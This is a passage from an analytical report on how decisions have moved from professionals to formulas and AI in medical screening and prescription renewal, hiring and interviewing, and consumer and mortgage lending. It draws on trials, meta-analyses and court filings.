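In each row of the last column, the alternative to the machine is somebody who isn't a doctor, or nothing at all. For example, no doctor was going to adjust a diabetic child's insulin at three in the morning. Risa Wolf and colleagues ran a randomised trial of eye testing in 164 young people with diabetes. Everyone who could take the autonomous test on the spot completed an eye exam, compared with 22% of those whom the clinic referred to a specialist.

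Despite that advantage, few patients get the eye test. Kevin Wu and colleagues found about 15,000 claims for it in a large insurance database, a tiny number for a country with some 38 million diabetics. A clinic has to buy a special camera, train someone to use it and fit the test into a short visit. Medicare has paid about $45 per test. At that rate, a clinic that spends $15,000 on a camera needs more than 330 tests to earn it back, before it pays for staff or software. The FDA gave the machine full authority within about a year of the trial, but it has been used far less widely than CAD, which most American radiologists used even though it never had any authority.

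A sedation machine called Sedasys helps test this explanation, because a doctor was already doing its job. It gave healthy patients the drug propofol during colonoscopies, monitored their breathing, and reduced the dose if they were in trouble. The task was narrow, the feedback was immediate, and the machine cost perhaps $200 per procedure, while an anaesthetist might charge up to $2,000. The American Society of Anesthesiologists opposed it. The FDA rejected it in 2010 and approved it in 2013, on condition that an anaesthesia professional be available nearby. Despite the narrow task and the large saving, Johnson & Johnson sold it to only a few hospitals and gave up in 2016. Some doctors thought the sedation was too light, so the profession's opposition may not be the only reason it failed.

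### Breast screening in 2026

Many European screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, although fewer than one in a hundred shows cancer, so the second reading is an obvious task to give to AI. In Sweden's MASAI trial, the most important so far, an AI risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram, and the AI marked suspicious areas for them.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) gives the final results for nearly 106,000 women. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer. Interval cancers, which appear between a clear screening result and the next round, numbered 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without.

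Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents the trial's result as 12% fewer interval cancers. The margin of error runs from 35% fewer to 18% more, so the difference could be due to chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it did. The increase in cancers found at screening is more certain, though some of the extra cancers might never have harmed anyone.

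AI reduced the radiologists' reading in MASAI by 44%, according to the university, which means that only about 12% of the images went to a second reader. If at least one person must read every image, the largest possible reduction from double reading is 50%. A programme can save much more only by letting some images through with no human reader.

Researchers in Spain tested that step on 31,301 women. The AI declared low-risk mammograms normal and radiologists read the rest, which cut their work by 63.6%. *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* (Allegretto) reports that this approach found 15% more cancers but also recalled nearly 15% more women for further tests. Two radiologists read every mammogram separately for comparison, so no woman depended on the AI alone. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Chae, 2026) discusses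 a Norwegian study in which a similar approach would have removed about 70% of the reading and missed 2.7% of the cancers that radiologists had found. That study used old scans, so it too shows only what might have happened.

Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, says adoption is easy because a region mainly has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. Britain is moving more slowly, despite a shortage of radiologists. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* gives the shortage as 30%, with a forecast of 40% by 2028.

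The British government announced a trial called EDITH in February 2025. It was due to start that April, according to the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin*, but CNA reported its launch only in November 2026, in *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The protocol, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), randomly assigns clinic days to ordinary double reading, to AI checking after the radiologist, or to AI sorting the images beforehand, as in MASAI. At least one human expert reads every image, and people settle any disagreement. Enrolment of 660,000 women runs until November 2028, and the researchers want over three years of follow-up to count interval cancers. Britain may therefore have to wait until about 2032 for the kind of result Sweden already has.

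This caution is partly technical. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a Google system tested on 115,973 stored mammograms from the NHS. It caught 54.1% of cancers, including those that surfaced later, while the first human reader caught 43.7%. When the system was connected to 12 working sites, the images differed enough from the stored ones that the researchers had to reset its threshold. The abdominal-pain program had also lost accuracy when it moved to new hospitals. But a short local test can detect a shifted threshold, so the need for that test doesn't by itself justify a six-year wait.

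### Language models with and without doctors

Language models can diagnose from a written description of the patient. In 2024 Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose difficult written cases with either GPT-4 and their usual reference tools or the usual tools alone. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. As in the older experiments with formulas, people who could consult the better predictor missed out on most of its advantage.

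GPT-4 is old, and newer models would probably have a larger lead on such cases. The format overstates the model's ability, though, because somebody has already examined the patient and picked out the relevant facts. Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford tested what happens when ordinary people have to supply the facts. Given the full written scenario, the language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. When nearly 1,300 members of the public used the same models to work through the scenarios, they identified one in under 35%, which was no better than people who used whatever sources they normally would. People left out important details and misread or ignored some correct suggestions. A system meant to work without a doctor has to be good at both interviewing patients and diagnosing them.

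Workflow seems to matter here as much as it did in the 1980s. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI tested an assistant that ran in the background while clinicians filled in the patient's record. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and staff had to respond only to red. Across almost 40,000 visits in 2025, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed a sample of the records. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries. But this tool had an effect in real clinics, and clinicians didn't have to decide to ask it for help, whereas Goh's doctors, who had a chat window, gained almost nothing.

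### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah announced a programme that lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The Utah Department of Commerce calls it the first state-approved programme of its kind in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the shortage of doctors and the cost of appointments as the reasons for the programme. The AI can only extend a prescription that a clinician has already written, by 30, 60 or 90 days. Patients upload identification and pay $4, according to Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026).

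State and federal law don't allow an AI program to renew prescriptions. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend state rules for a company's experiment, however, and the FDA signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The office, a small part of the commerce department, made an exception that the medical licensing authorities had not asked for. Some of the clinicians in charge of licensing said the pilot had blindsided them, according to Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026). The Medical Licensing Board wrote to the office in April, and by July it wanted the pilot stopped, according to *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026).

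In the middle of 2026, doctors were still checking the output of Doctronic's prescription renewal AI in Utah, though headlines had described it as renewing prescriptions without a doctor. The plan was for it to do so after physicians had checked its output for the first 250 patients. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that the pilot was still in this review phase after its first five months of results. The AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations.

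At those rates, 1,000 requests would produce 720 recommended renewals, and a doctor would disagree with about 65 of them. Some disagreements may be trivial, and two doctors would also sometimes disagree with each other. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, so the state has started an independent review. The sample is also too small to measure rare harm reliably. Even if doctors found no dangerous mistake in 250 renewals, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%.

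Another dispute is whether the pilot should require the AI to have access to the patient's existing health record. A safe renewal can depend on a recent blood test or a diagnosis that the patient forgets to mention. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers this question and compares the AI's information with what clinicians normally have when they renew prescriptions. That is the right comparison, because a doctor who approves a refill request between appointments may not have studied the record either.

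Before the pilot, Doctronic published a comparison of its AI with clinicians in urgent-care video visits. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that the AI and the clinicians reached the same diagnosis in four out of five cases and chose compatible treatments in 99%. The company was testing its own product, and agreement with a clinician doesn't prove the AI was right. Renewals are also an easier task than diagnosis, which may explain why Utah started with them.

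Europe has permitted a few other systems to act alone. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit received European approval for ChestLink, which reports chest X-rays as normal without a radiologist when it finds nothing wrong. DERM, a British system for skin lesions, received approval in 2025 to rule out cancer without a dermatologist. Both systems decide only the easy cases, in which they find no sign of disease, and leave the rest to doctors, as in the Spanish screening experiment. Missing a disease can be fatal, but the disease usually becomes apparent later, so a hospital that follows its patients can count these mistakes.

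### Permission and uptake

In these cases, getting permission to act and getting used were separate hurdles. Machines got permission most easily where no doctor was available to do the work, as with AEDs, insulin pumps and the eye test. Utah's argument for its pilot fits the same pattern. But the pattern rests on a handful of cases, and the devices also had narrow tasks, so it is hard to separate the effect of a narrow task from that of having no doctor available. Sedasys, which met stiff resistance in a room that already had an anaesthetist, is the best evidence that a narrow task isn't enough.

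The FDA sometimes gave permission quickly. It cleared the eye test in the year the trial was published, and approved the first closed-loop pump on a study of 124 people. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that safety slows some uses of AI, as the British screening trial shows, but regulatory approval was not the slow step for these two devices.

Payment and workflow determined how far a tool spread, whether or not it had authority. CAD was paid for and fitted into the radiologist's routine, so it spread despite doing little good. The eye test got a billing code three years after approval, but it still needed new equipment and extra minutes in a busy clinic. The abdominal-pain program saved money, but nobody could easily collect the savings. Language models remove one of these obstacles, because they can read the record and spare the doctor the typing that made MYCIN impractical, but they don't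 change who gets the savings.

A shortage of doctors encourages health services to hand decisions to AI, but its first effect is usually to give the remaining doctors more work. Sweden responded by having one radiologist read images that two used to read. This makes sense for a health service, since removing the second reader saves almost half the work without changing who is responsible. Removing the last reader would save the rest, but it would raise the question of who is responsible. Medicine could therefore keep one human reader per image for many years, even if AI keeps improving.

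Professional control is harder to judge. British doctors mostly liked the abdominal-pain program, which never threatened to replace them, while American anaesthetists opposed a machine that did. If professions generally behave this way, they will put up little resistance to AI systems that give advice but a lot to systems that make decisions. Utah got around this by letting an office outside the medical profession waive the rules. Any state that copies the arrangement could hand over authority much faster than the past fifty years suggest, at least for routine work such as prescription renewals, which few doctors want to keep.

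## Hiring: tests and formulas against the interview

Private employers have incentives that parole boards and most hospitals lack. They compete with one another and pay for their own bad hires, and no licensing law requires them to interview anyone. If competition moves decisions to machines quickly, it should have done so in hiring within a few years of Meehl's book. Yet in 2013 Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues still described expert judgment as the usual way to combine what a firm knows about an applicant, in *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*. This makes hiring the hardest case to reconcile with the forecast of a quick handover.

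### What a formula is worth in hires

Kuncel and colleagues collected 17 studies in which experts and a formula used the same information, such as test scores, interview ratings and performance in work exercises, about the same kind of applicant. The experts knew the job and the organisation, and many of them also had information that was not included in the formula. The table shows the average correlation between each method's predictions and what happened later.

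| Outcome | Formula | Expert judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Job performance | .44 | .28 |
| Advancement | .42 | .36 |
| Success in training | .31 | .16 |
| Grades | .58 | .48 |
| Other academic success | .47 | .46 |

The formula had the higher correlation in 24 of the 25 samples, and the exception covered only 38 students. Some of these leads are inflated, because the researchers tested the formula on the same sample they used to build it. The strictest correction for this removed the formula's lead on two of the five outcomes but did not put it behind on either. The formulas were often very simple, and in five of the nine samples on job performance they just gave every score equal weight. Neumann et al. (2021) describe a rule of this kind, which adds up a test score, a grade and an interview rating. A small firm could use it without any data on past employees.

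Suppose half of all applicants would do the job acceptably and a firm hires 30% of applicants. Hiring by lottery would give it 50 acceptable employees out of every 100 hired. Expert judgment, which has a correlation of .28 with job performance, would give it about 63, and a formula, with a correlation of .44, about 71. Kuncel and colleagues say that expert judgment loses a quarter of the improvement that selection could bring. By their own averages the loss is more than a third, because expert judgment adds 13 acceptable employees to the lottery's 50 and the formula adds 21.

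The tests that go into such formulas predict job performance less well than psychologists used to think. For decades the standard estimate of the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance was .51. In 2022 Paul Sackett and three colleagues cut this to .31, which lowers the share of variation in performance that ability explains from about 26% to 10%. Researchers can only measure the performance of people a firm has hired. If the firm hired by test score, the low scorers are missing and the correlation looks too small, so earlier researchers had adjusted their results upward. Sackett's team pointed out that many of the studies had tested existing employees whom the firm had chosen in other ways, so few low scorers were missing and the adjustment was too large.

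The revision doesn't affect the comparison in the table, because Kuncel and colleagues made no such adjustment, but it does change the ranking of the individual predictors. In Sackett's estimates, the best single predictor is a structured interview (.42), in which every applicant gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a fixed scale. The figure for an ordinary unstructured interview is only .19. So employers had good reason to interview applicants, but they made the mistake of leaving the interviews unstructured and then weighing them against everything else in their heads.

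### A test in fifteen firms

The best evidence from real hiring comes from *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018), which studied 15 firms that employed people in the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Turnover was a serious problem for these firms because the median worker left after 99 days, and the first few weeks were paid training.

The firms bought an online test with questions on technical skills, personality, cognitive skills and how the applicant would handle situations at work. Its vendor had matched earlier applicants' answers with their later performance, which makes this an actuarial method in the strict sense. The test rated 48% of applicants green, 32% yellow and 20% red. The firms encouraged hiring managers to consider the colour but let them hire whomever they liked.

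Because the firms introduced the test at different times in different places, the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it, using records of nearly 266,000 hires. Workers hired with the test stayed just over 25% longer and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to last a year. These firms had chosen to buy the test, so other firms might gain less.

Hoffman and colleagues then measured how often managers departed from the test, counting an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one did. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions open to them. A manager whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who stayed about 6% less time. If managers had been using good private information, those who made more exceptions should have ended up with better workers.

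Exceptions had a larger effect on the benefit of testing, most of which depended on whether managers followed the test's advice. Testing lengthened job stays by about 25% at locations with an average exception rate. The estimates imply a gain of about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher, and about 45% where it was one standard deviation lower.

One objection is that the data show who was hired but not who received an offer, so a manager whose green applicants all turned the job down would seem to have ignored them. Hoffman and colleagues checked this by looking only at cases with at least as many green applicants as openings, and the result held. They also compared red applicants hired as exceptions with green and yellow applicants whom the same manager passed over and hired in a later month. The passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than the reds, and the yellows about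 12% longer.

The second objection is that managers may have been looking for something other than how long a hire would stay. The researchers also had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the hires. Exceptions were no more productive, though these estimates are too imprecise to rule out a small difference. The managers weren't randomly given more or less freedom, so the study doesn't establish what a ban on exceptions would do. It also covers only simple jobs done alone, where private knowledge about an applicant probably matters least. A manager choosing an engineer for her own team might do better.

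### Why employers kept the interview

In a 2008 article on "stubborn reliance on intuition," the psychologist Scott Highhouse argued that employers hold two mistaken beliefs: that an employee's performance can be predicted almost perfectly, and that experience makes a person better at predicting it. Anyone who believes the first will find a correlation of .44 disappointing, since it leaves about 80% of the variation in performance unexplained. An interviewer who promises to see the whole person appears to offer more. Her predictions are usually less accurate than a formula's, as the Kuncel averages show, but employers don't see her error as they do the formula's.

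Experience should correct the second belief, but hiring managers get very poor feedback. They learn how a new employee is doing only months later, and they never learn how a rejected applicant would have done. In the firms that Hoffman and colleagues studied, the people who hired generally didn't supervise the workers afterwards, so they might never have heard about the failures. Even perfect records wouldn't help one manager much. To detect the difference between 63 and 71 good hires in 100 with reasonable confidence, she would need to make more than 500 hires by each method. A large employer could do that in a year, but most managers won't make that many hires in a career.

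Experiments show that feedback on a formula can also make people less willing to use it. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to forecast how well business students had done, based on their applications. The participants then chose whether their pay would depend on their own forecasts or a statistical model's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform them. They seemed to forgive their own mistakes more easily than the model's. Dietvorst and his colleagues called this reluctance to use the model "algorithm aversion".

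In 2018 the same team found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts slightly, and that their accuracy improved as a result. Letting them move a forecast by two percentile points worked about as well as letting them move it by ten. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the experiment with a model whose reasoning people could inspect. Again, people were more willing to use the model when they could adjust its forecasts, but seeing its reasoning made little difference.

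A manager who may change each applicant's score by at most two points out of 100 can reverse only near-ties. She would feel that she was still choosing, but the formula would settle nearly every case. An employer who wanted to limit exceptions might meet less resistance by allowing these small adjustments than by forbidding all exceptions, and would lose little even if the manager's adjustments were no better than chance.

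Other researchers found the opposite of aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. The experiments tested different choices, though MIT's *How we really judge AI* presents the two findings as a puzzle. Dietvorst's participants had often seen the model fail and were choosing between it and themselves, while Logg's mostly hadn't seen it fail and were comparing it with strangers. The preference for the algorithm weakened when Logg's participants had to choose between its estimate and their own. National security professionals also gave its advice less weight than laypeople did, which made them less accurate. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) likewise describes aversion as often stronger among experts. A hiring manager is closer to Dietvorst's participants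 than to Logg's, because she has her own opinion and considers herself an expert.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines 163 studies with 82,078 participants to predict which reaction will occur. People had a modest preference for AI, of 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it was more capable than a person and saw no need to treat each case individually. If either condition was missing, they preferred a person by 0.50 standard deviations. In MIT Sloan's example, a recruiter may consider screening and ranking résumés impersonal work. She would probably feel differently about choosing a colleague. That would explain why employers let software sort applications but still insist on meeting the finalists, even though the formula still has an advantage at that stage.

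Reluctance to accept AI may also be fading. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from more than 119,000 people and found that it was small overall and decreasing. But much of this research measures whether people say they would use or trust AI, which is indirect evidence of whether managers would give up a decision that is part of their job.

Competition led the 15 firms to buy a test but didn't force them to make managers follow it, probably because the savings at stake were too small. Suppose a firm has 1,000 workers who stay six months on average, so it hires 2,000 people a year. If a test made them stay 25% longer, the firm would need to hire only 1,600. At $2,000 to recruit and train each one, it would save $800,000 a year, or 2.5% of a $32 million wage bill. That is well worth having, but a rival that went without it would not go out of business, and its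 managers might never learn what they were missing.

### How American employers came to drop their tests

Employment tests were common in large American firms by the 1960s, but many firms later gave them up. The Duke Power Company in North Carolina had long kept Black workers in its lowest-paid department. On the day in 1965 when the Civil Rights Act's ban on job discrimination took effect, it began requiring new applicants for its better jobs to pass two aptitude tests, on top of having a high-school diploma. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled that an employer may not use a test that excludes Black applicants at a higher rate, even unintentionally, unless it can show that the test is related to the job.

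The ruling allowed tests that predicted performance, but employers had to prove that theirs did. This could mean an expensive study for each kind of job, followed by a lawsuit over the study. Under federal guidelines issued in 1978, agencies generally treat it as evidence of discrimination if one group is selected at less than four-fifths the rate of the group selected most often. Many employers decided it was cheaper and safer to stop testing.

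The federal government also gave up a hiring exam. From 1974 it used the Professional and Administrative Career Examination to fill entry-level posts in more than 100 occupations. Black and Hispanic applicants passed at much lower rates, and a group of them sued in 1979. In a 1981 settlement, the government agreed to abolish the exam, and for years afterwards agencies filled many of those jobs without a common written test. A court did not end the settlement until August 2025.

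A second federal test, the General Aptitude Test Battery, failed for a different reason. In the 1980s, state employment offices used it to decide which job-seekers to refer to employers. To avoid excluding minority applicants, they ranked each person only against others of the same race. Congress banned such adjustments in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Using unadjusted scores would have sharply reduced the number of Black and Hispanic applicants the offices referred, so they largely stopped using the test for referrals.

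Courts and legislators cared about who got the jobs as well as how well they did them, and a formula fitted only to performance doesn't address who gets them. Neither test was withdrawn because interviewers had turned out to predict better. Tests also faced stricter legal scrutiny than interviews did. The Supreme Court didn't apply the *Griggs* rule to managers' subjective judgments until 1988. A test produces a score for every applicant, which makes a difference between groups easy to prove. An interviewer's bias is hard to see in any one decision, but it can be large. In an experiment by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, published in 2004, résumés with names common among white Americans got 50% more calls from employers than identical ones with names common among Black Americans.

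Employers returned to tests in the 1990s, when computers made them cheap to give and score. David Autor and David Scarborough studied a retail chain that introduced one and reported in 2008 that workers stayed about 12% longer. Minority applicants scored lower on average, yet the share of minority workers among those hired did not fall, apparently because managers had already been screening out much the same people through informal judgment. Forecasts of a steady advance of AI in hiring should still allow for a reversal, since American employers turned away from tests once before, within a few years and for reasons that had little to do with accuracy.

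### AI interviewers with human recruiters

Language models can now conduct the interview itself. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes an experiment at a recruitment company that received about 70,000 applications for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, a voice AI interviewer, or a choice between the two. Everyone then took a standard test of language and analytical skills. A human recruiter reviewed each applicant's interview and test and decided whether to make an offer.

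Of the applicants interviewed by AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those interviewed by a person, a relative increase of 12%. The company's recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. Applicants interviewed by AI were also 17% more likely to be hired and still in the job a month later. Among people who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to last the month, which suggests that the higher offer rate was not just a result of recruiters becoming too generous. According to a 2026 revision of the paper, the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

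The AI's advantage seems to have come from consistency. It covered more of the required topics on average and drew out more of the kind of answers that predicted an offer in human interviews. Applicants rated the two kinds of interview about equally, although they found the AI less natural. Gender discrimination was reported by 3.3% of applicants interviewed by the AI, compared with 6% of those interviewed by humans. When applicants had a choice, 78% picked the AI, and those who did had lower test scores on average. About 5% of applicants ended the AI interview because they didn't want to talk to an AI, and 7% of the AI interviews had technical problems.

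The result comes from one company and one kind of job, a limit that *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) also points out. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post with the company after the study ended. Even so, this large randomised experiment with real jobs at stake is strong evidence that AI can do the interviewer's part of the work.

Kuncel and colleagues concluded that people are good at collecting information about applicants and poor at combining it, but the company in this experiment gave the collecting to AI and left the combining to people. An obvious next experiment would let a formula turn the interview score and the test results into an offer, with recruiters handling only the exceptions. This might also save recruiters time. According to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*, they needed about twice as long to review an AI-led interview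 as one they had conducted themselves. As interviews become cheaper, the human decision accounts for a larger share of the cost.

### Rejections that nobody reviews

An offer commits the employer to paying someone, while the employer rarely sees any loss from a rejection, so employers have been much readier to automate rejections than offers. For a 2021 report by Harvard Business School and Accenture, Joseph Fuller and colleagues surveyed executives in the United States, Britain and Germany. Nearly half of the companies filtered out applicants with a gap of more than six months in their work history. 88% of employers agreed that their systems screened out qualified candidates for highly skilled jobs because the candidates didn't match the exact criteria.

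Most such filters are mechanical rules but not actuarial ones. Somebody in the company chose the six-month limit, and probably nobody checked whether people with gaps did worse at the job. So employers who distrust a tested formula for the final decision often use an untested one for the initial screening. They do this because a recruiter with 1,000 applications for one job will not read them all, and without a filter she may read only the first hundred.

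Some applicants drop out without anyone deciding to reject them. *Better Together* (2025) describes an experiment that invited all 4,323 applicants for four real jobs to an AI interview lasting about half an hour. Only 1,108 completed it. For the other 3,215, the interview requirement had much the same effect as a rejection, though some may not have wanted the job very much.

It is unclear how many rejections in late 2026 happen without human review, because surveys usually ask only whether a company uses AI in hiring, which could mean anything from writing the advertisement to rejecting the applicant. *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal lawsuit in California, may eventually produce better figures. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's recruiting software and got none. One rejection reached him at 1:50 in the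 morning, less than an hour after he applied. In 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let him argue that Workday acted as the employers' agent and was itself liable for discrimination. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join a collective claim, and in June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

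More than 15,000 people have now joined the age claim. In two filings on 10 November, Workday asked the judge to break up that group and refuse a wider class action over race, sex, age and disability, which could cover millions of applicants (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." It says each employer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features, which compare applications with a job's requirements or bring up past applicants, and that the employer's own recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI ever scored most of the people who joined.

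The filings include a rare measure of actual use. Of roughly 600 employers that the plaintiffs named in their statements, 112 had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 had not. If that is right, fewer than one in five used the kind of AI at issue, and many of the rejections that applicants blame on it must have come from people or simpler filters. Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. That argument is weaker because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway. Comparing the rates would be more useful, but the filings give no count of applicants whom the software rejected.

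The dispute is about the difference between formal and real authority. Workday argues that the recruiter decides because she can reject an applicant. The plaintiffs argue that the ranking decides if she never reaches the applicants at the bottom. Either can be true of the same software, depending on how many applications each employer's recruiters have to read. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on the ground that people made the decisions, employers and vendors will have a reason to keep a recruiter formally in charge of every rejection, whether or not she reads the application. If it loses, vendors may have to choose, as employers did after *Griggs*, between proving that their rankings predict performance and switching them off.

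## Lending, trading and weapons: handover under competition

Lenders, stock exchanges and armies can all lose quickly to a faster or more accurate rival. If competition can overcome the resistance that slowed handover in parole and hiring, it should do so in these fields. Machines took over many decisions in lending and trading, but the change took about twenty years in consumer lending, and regulators helped it along in both fields. Armies let machines shoot down incoming missiles, but a person still usually chooses which people to attack.

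### Credit scores from 1941 to the 1970s

In 1941 David Durand published a study comparing instalment loans that borrowers had repaid with loans that had gone bad. He turned the differences into an "efficiency index" for rating borrowers. According to *Where Did Credit Scores Come From?*, lenders didn't take up his approach right away. William Fair and Earl Isaac founded a company in 1956 to sell credit scores, as Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* recounts. Two years later they wrote to the fifty largest American lenders offering to explain the idea, and one replied.

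Large shops and finance companies began scoring credit applicants in the late 1950s. By the end of the 1970s, most of the largest banks, finance companies and card issuers did so, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007). Scoring had therefore taken nearly forty years to spread this widely after Durand's study, and about twenty after its first commercial use. Lenders were quicker than parole boards, which took between 50 and 76 years, but they still took decades despite competition.

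Scoring suited small loans because a scoring system costs a lot to develop but almost nothing to apply to one more applicant. Paying a loan officer to review a small credit-card account could easily use up the profit on it. The Federal Reserve Board thinks lenders probably couldn't have offered cards on such a scale, at the rates they charged, without scoring. So many of the decisions given to formulas were ones no officer would have had time to make, much as no doctor was going to adjust a child's insulin at night.

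Lenders also found out fairly soon whether a score worked, because missed payments showed up in their own accounts within months. According to figures from Fair and Isaac's company, about 40% of new accounts went badly wrong when the borrower scored below 520, compared with less than 1% at 760 or above. Like employers, lenders don't see how the applicants they reject would have done. But they can approve a few people below the cut-off and count the losses, whereas an employer who tried this would have to pay each person a salary.

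### How the law helped

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act took effect in October 1975 and at first banned discrimination by sex or marital status (Rohner, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*). Congress broadened it in 1976, and it now also covers race, religion, national origin and age. The Federal Reserve's rules under the Act distinguish lending decisions based on a judgmental system from those based on a statistically sound scoring system. For a scoring system to qualify as sound, the lender must base it on recent applicants who did and didn't prove creditworthy, build it to judge creditworthiness, use accepted statistical methods, and recheck it periodically.

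The Federal Reserve Board notes that a lender whose credit scoring system meets Reg B's definition may use age to predict repayment, provided age doesn't count against people aged 62 or over. BankersOnline's *Credit scoring systems under Reg B* points out that the definition matters only for systems that consider age, and that a lender may legally automate decisions without meeting it.

The evidence that scores provided was probably the more useful protection for lenders. Lenders have to give rejected applicants reasons, and a score supplies them. American Banker's *Scoring puts up higher numbers* describes scoring as a way for banks to comply with fair-lending law. Employers faced a similar demand for proof after *Griggs*, but they needed an expensive study for each kind of job, while lenders could validate their scores with repayment records they already kept. Similar law therefore encouraged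 lenders to use formulas but discouraged employers from using them. It is uncertain how much the Act sped up adoption by lenders, because scoring had already been spreading for more than fifteen years and nobody seems to have measured the rate before and after.

### Mortgages from 1995

In the early 1990s, underwriters still judged most American mortgage applications by hand, mostly following guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) describes the shift to automated underwriting. Freddie Mac published evidence in 1992 that credit scores predicted mortgage default, and in 1995 it released an underwriting program, Loan Prospector. The program marked most loans either "accept" or "caution", and Freddie Mac required an underwriter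 to review only those marked "caution". Fannie Mae released its own program at about the same time, but that program mainly applied the old manual rules at first.

The table combines their figures with one from Credit Slips' *Automated Underwriting* (2006), which covers all home mortgages in 2002.

| Period | Share through automated systems | Loans counted |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1997 | Under 25% | Loans eligible for either company's program |
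| 2000 | 56% | Purchases by each company |
| 2001 | 59% and 62% | Purchases by Fannie Mae and by Freddie Mac |
| 2002 | 60% | Purchases by each company |
| 2002 | About two-thirds | All home mortgages, including lenders' own systems |
| 2023 | About two-thirds | All new mortgages, the two companies' programs only |

The programs passed the halfway mark by 2000, five years after their release and eight years after Freddie Mac's evidence. Among the formulas covered so far, only the mammography software that Medicare paid for spread faster.

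Lenders hesitated at first because the savings were doubtful. An approval from Loan Prospector cost about $400 in 1995, and one lender told a trade journal, "We love LP, but it's still not cost-effective." Neither Fannie Mae nor Freddie Mac would accept a decision from the other's program. Use rose sharply in 1998, when falling interest rates led many borrowers to refinance and lenders would otherwise have had to hire many more underwriters. Inman News' *Lenders reap tech paybacks* (2002) describes a survey in which retail lenders using the programs at the point of sale reported saving about $1,300 per loan. The survey came from Fannie Mae, which was selling one of the programs.

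Lenders faced pressure to use automated approval from loan buyers as well as from rival lenders. The two big buyers, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, would buy certain loans only if their own programs had approved them. They wrote the rules and also bore much of the loss when borrowers defaulted, so they had good reason to get the rules right. No comparable body can tell every parole board which score to use.

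### Approving more people with fewer defaults

*Automated Underwriting* (Gates, Waldron and Zorn, 2003) reproduces a test that Gates and Zorn had published with Vanessa Perry in 2002. The test used nearly 1,000 loans that Freddie Mac had bought in 1995 under a programme for lower-income borrowers. Underwriters had sorted the loans by hand into "accept" and "caution". The researchers ran the same loans through two versions of Loan Prospector, then checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind by mid-2001.

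The results cover four groups, based on whether the person and the program agreed. Combining the groups gives the relative delinquency rates below, where 1.00 is the rate for the whole sample.

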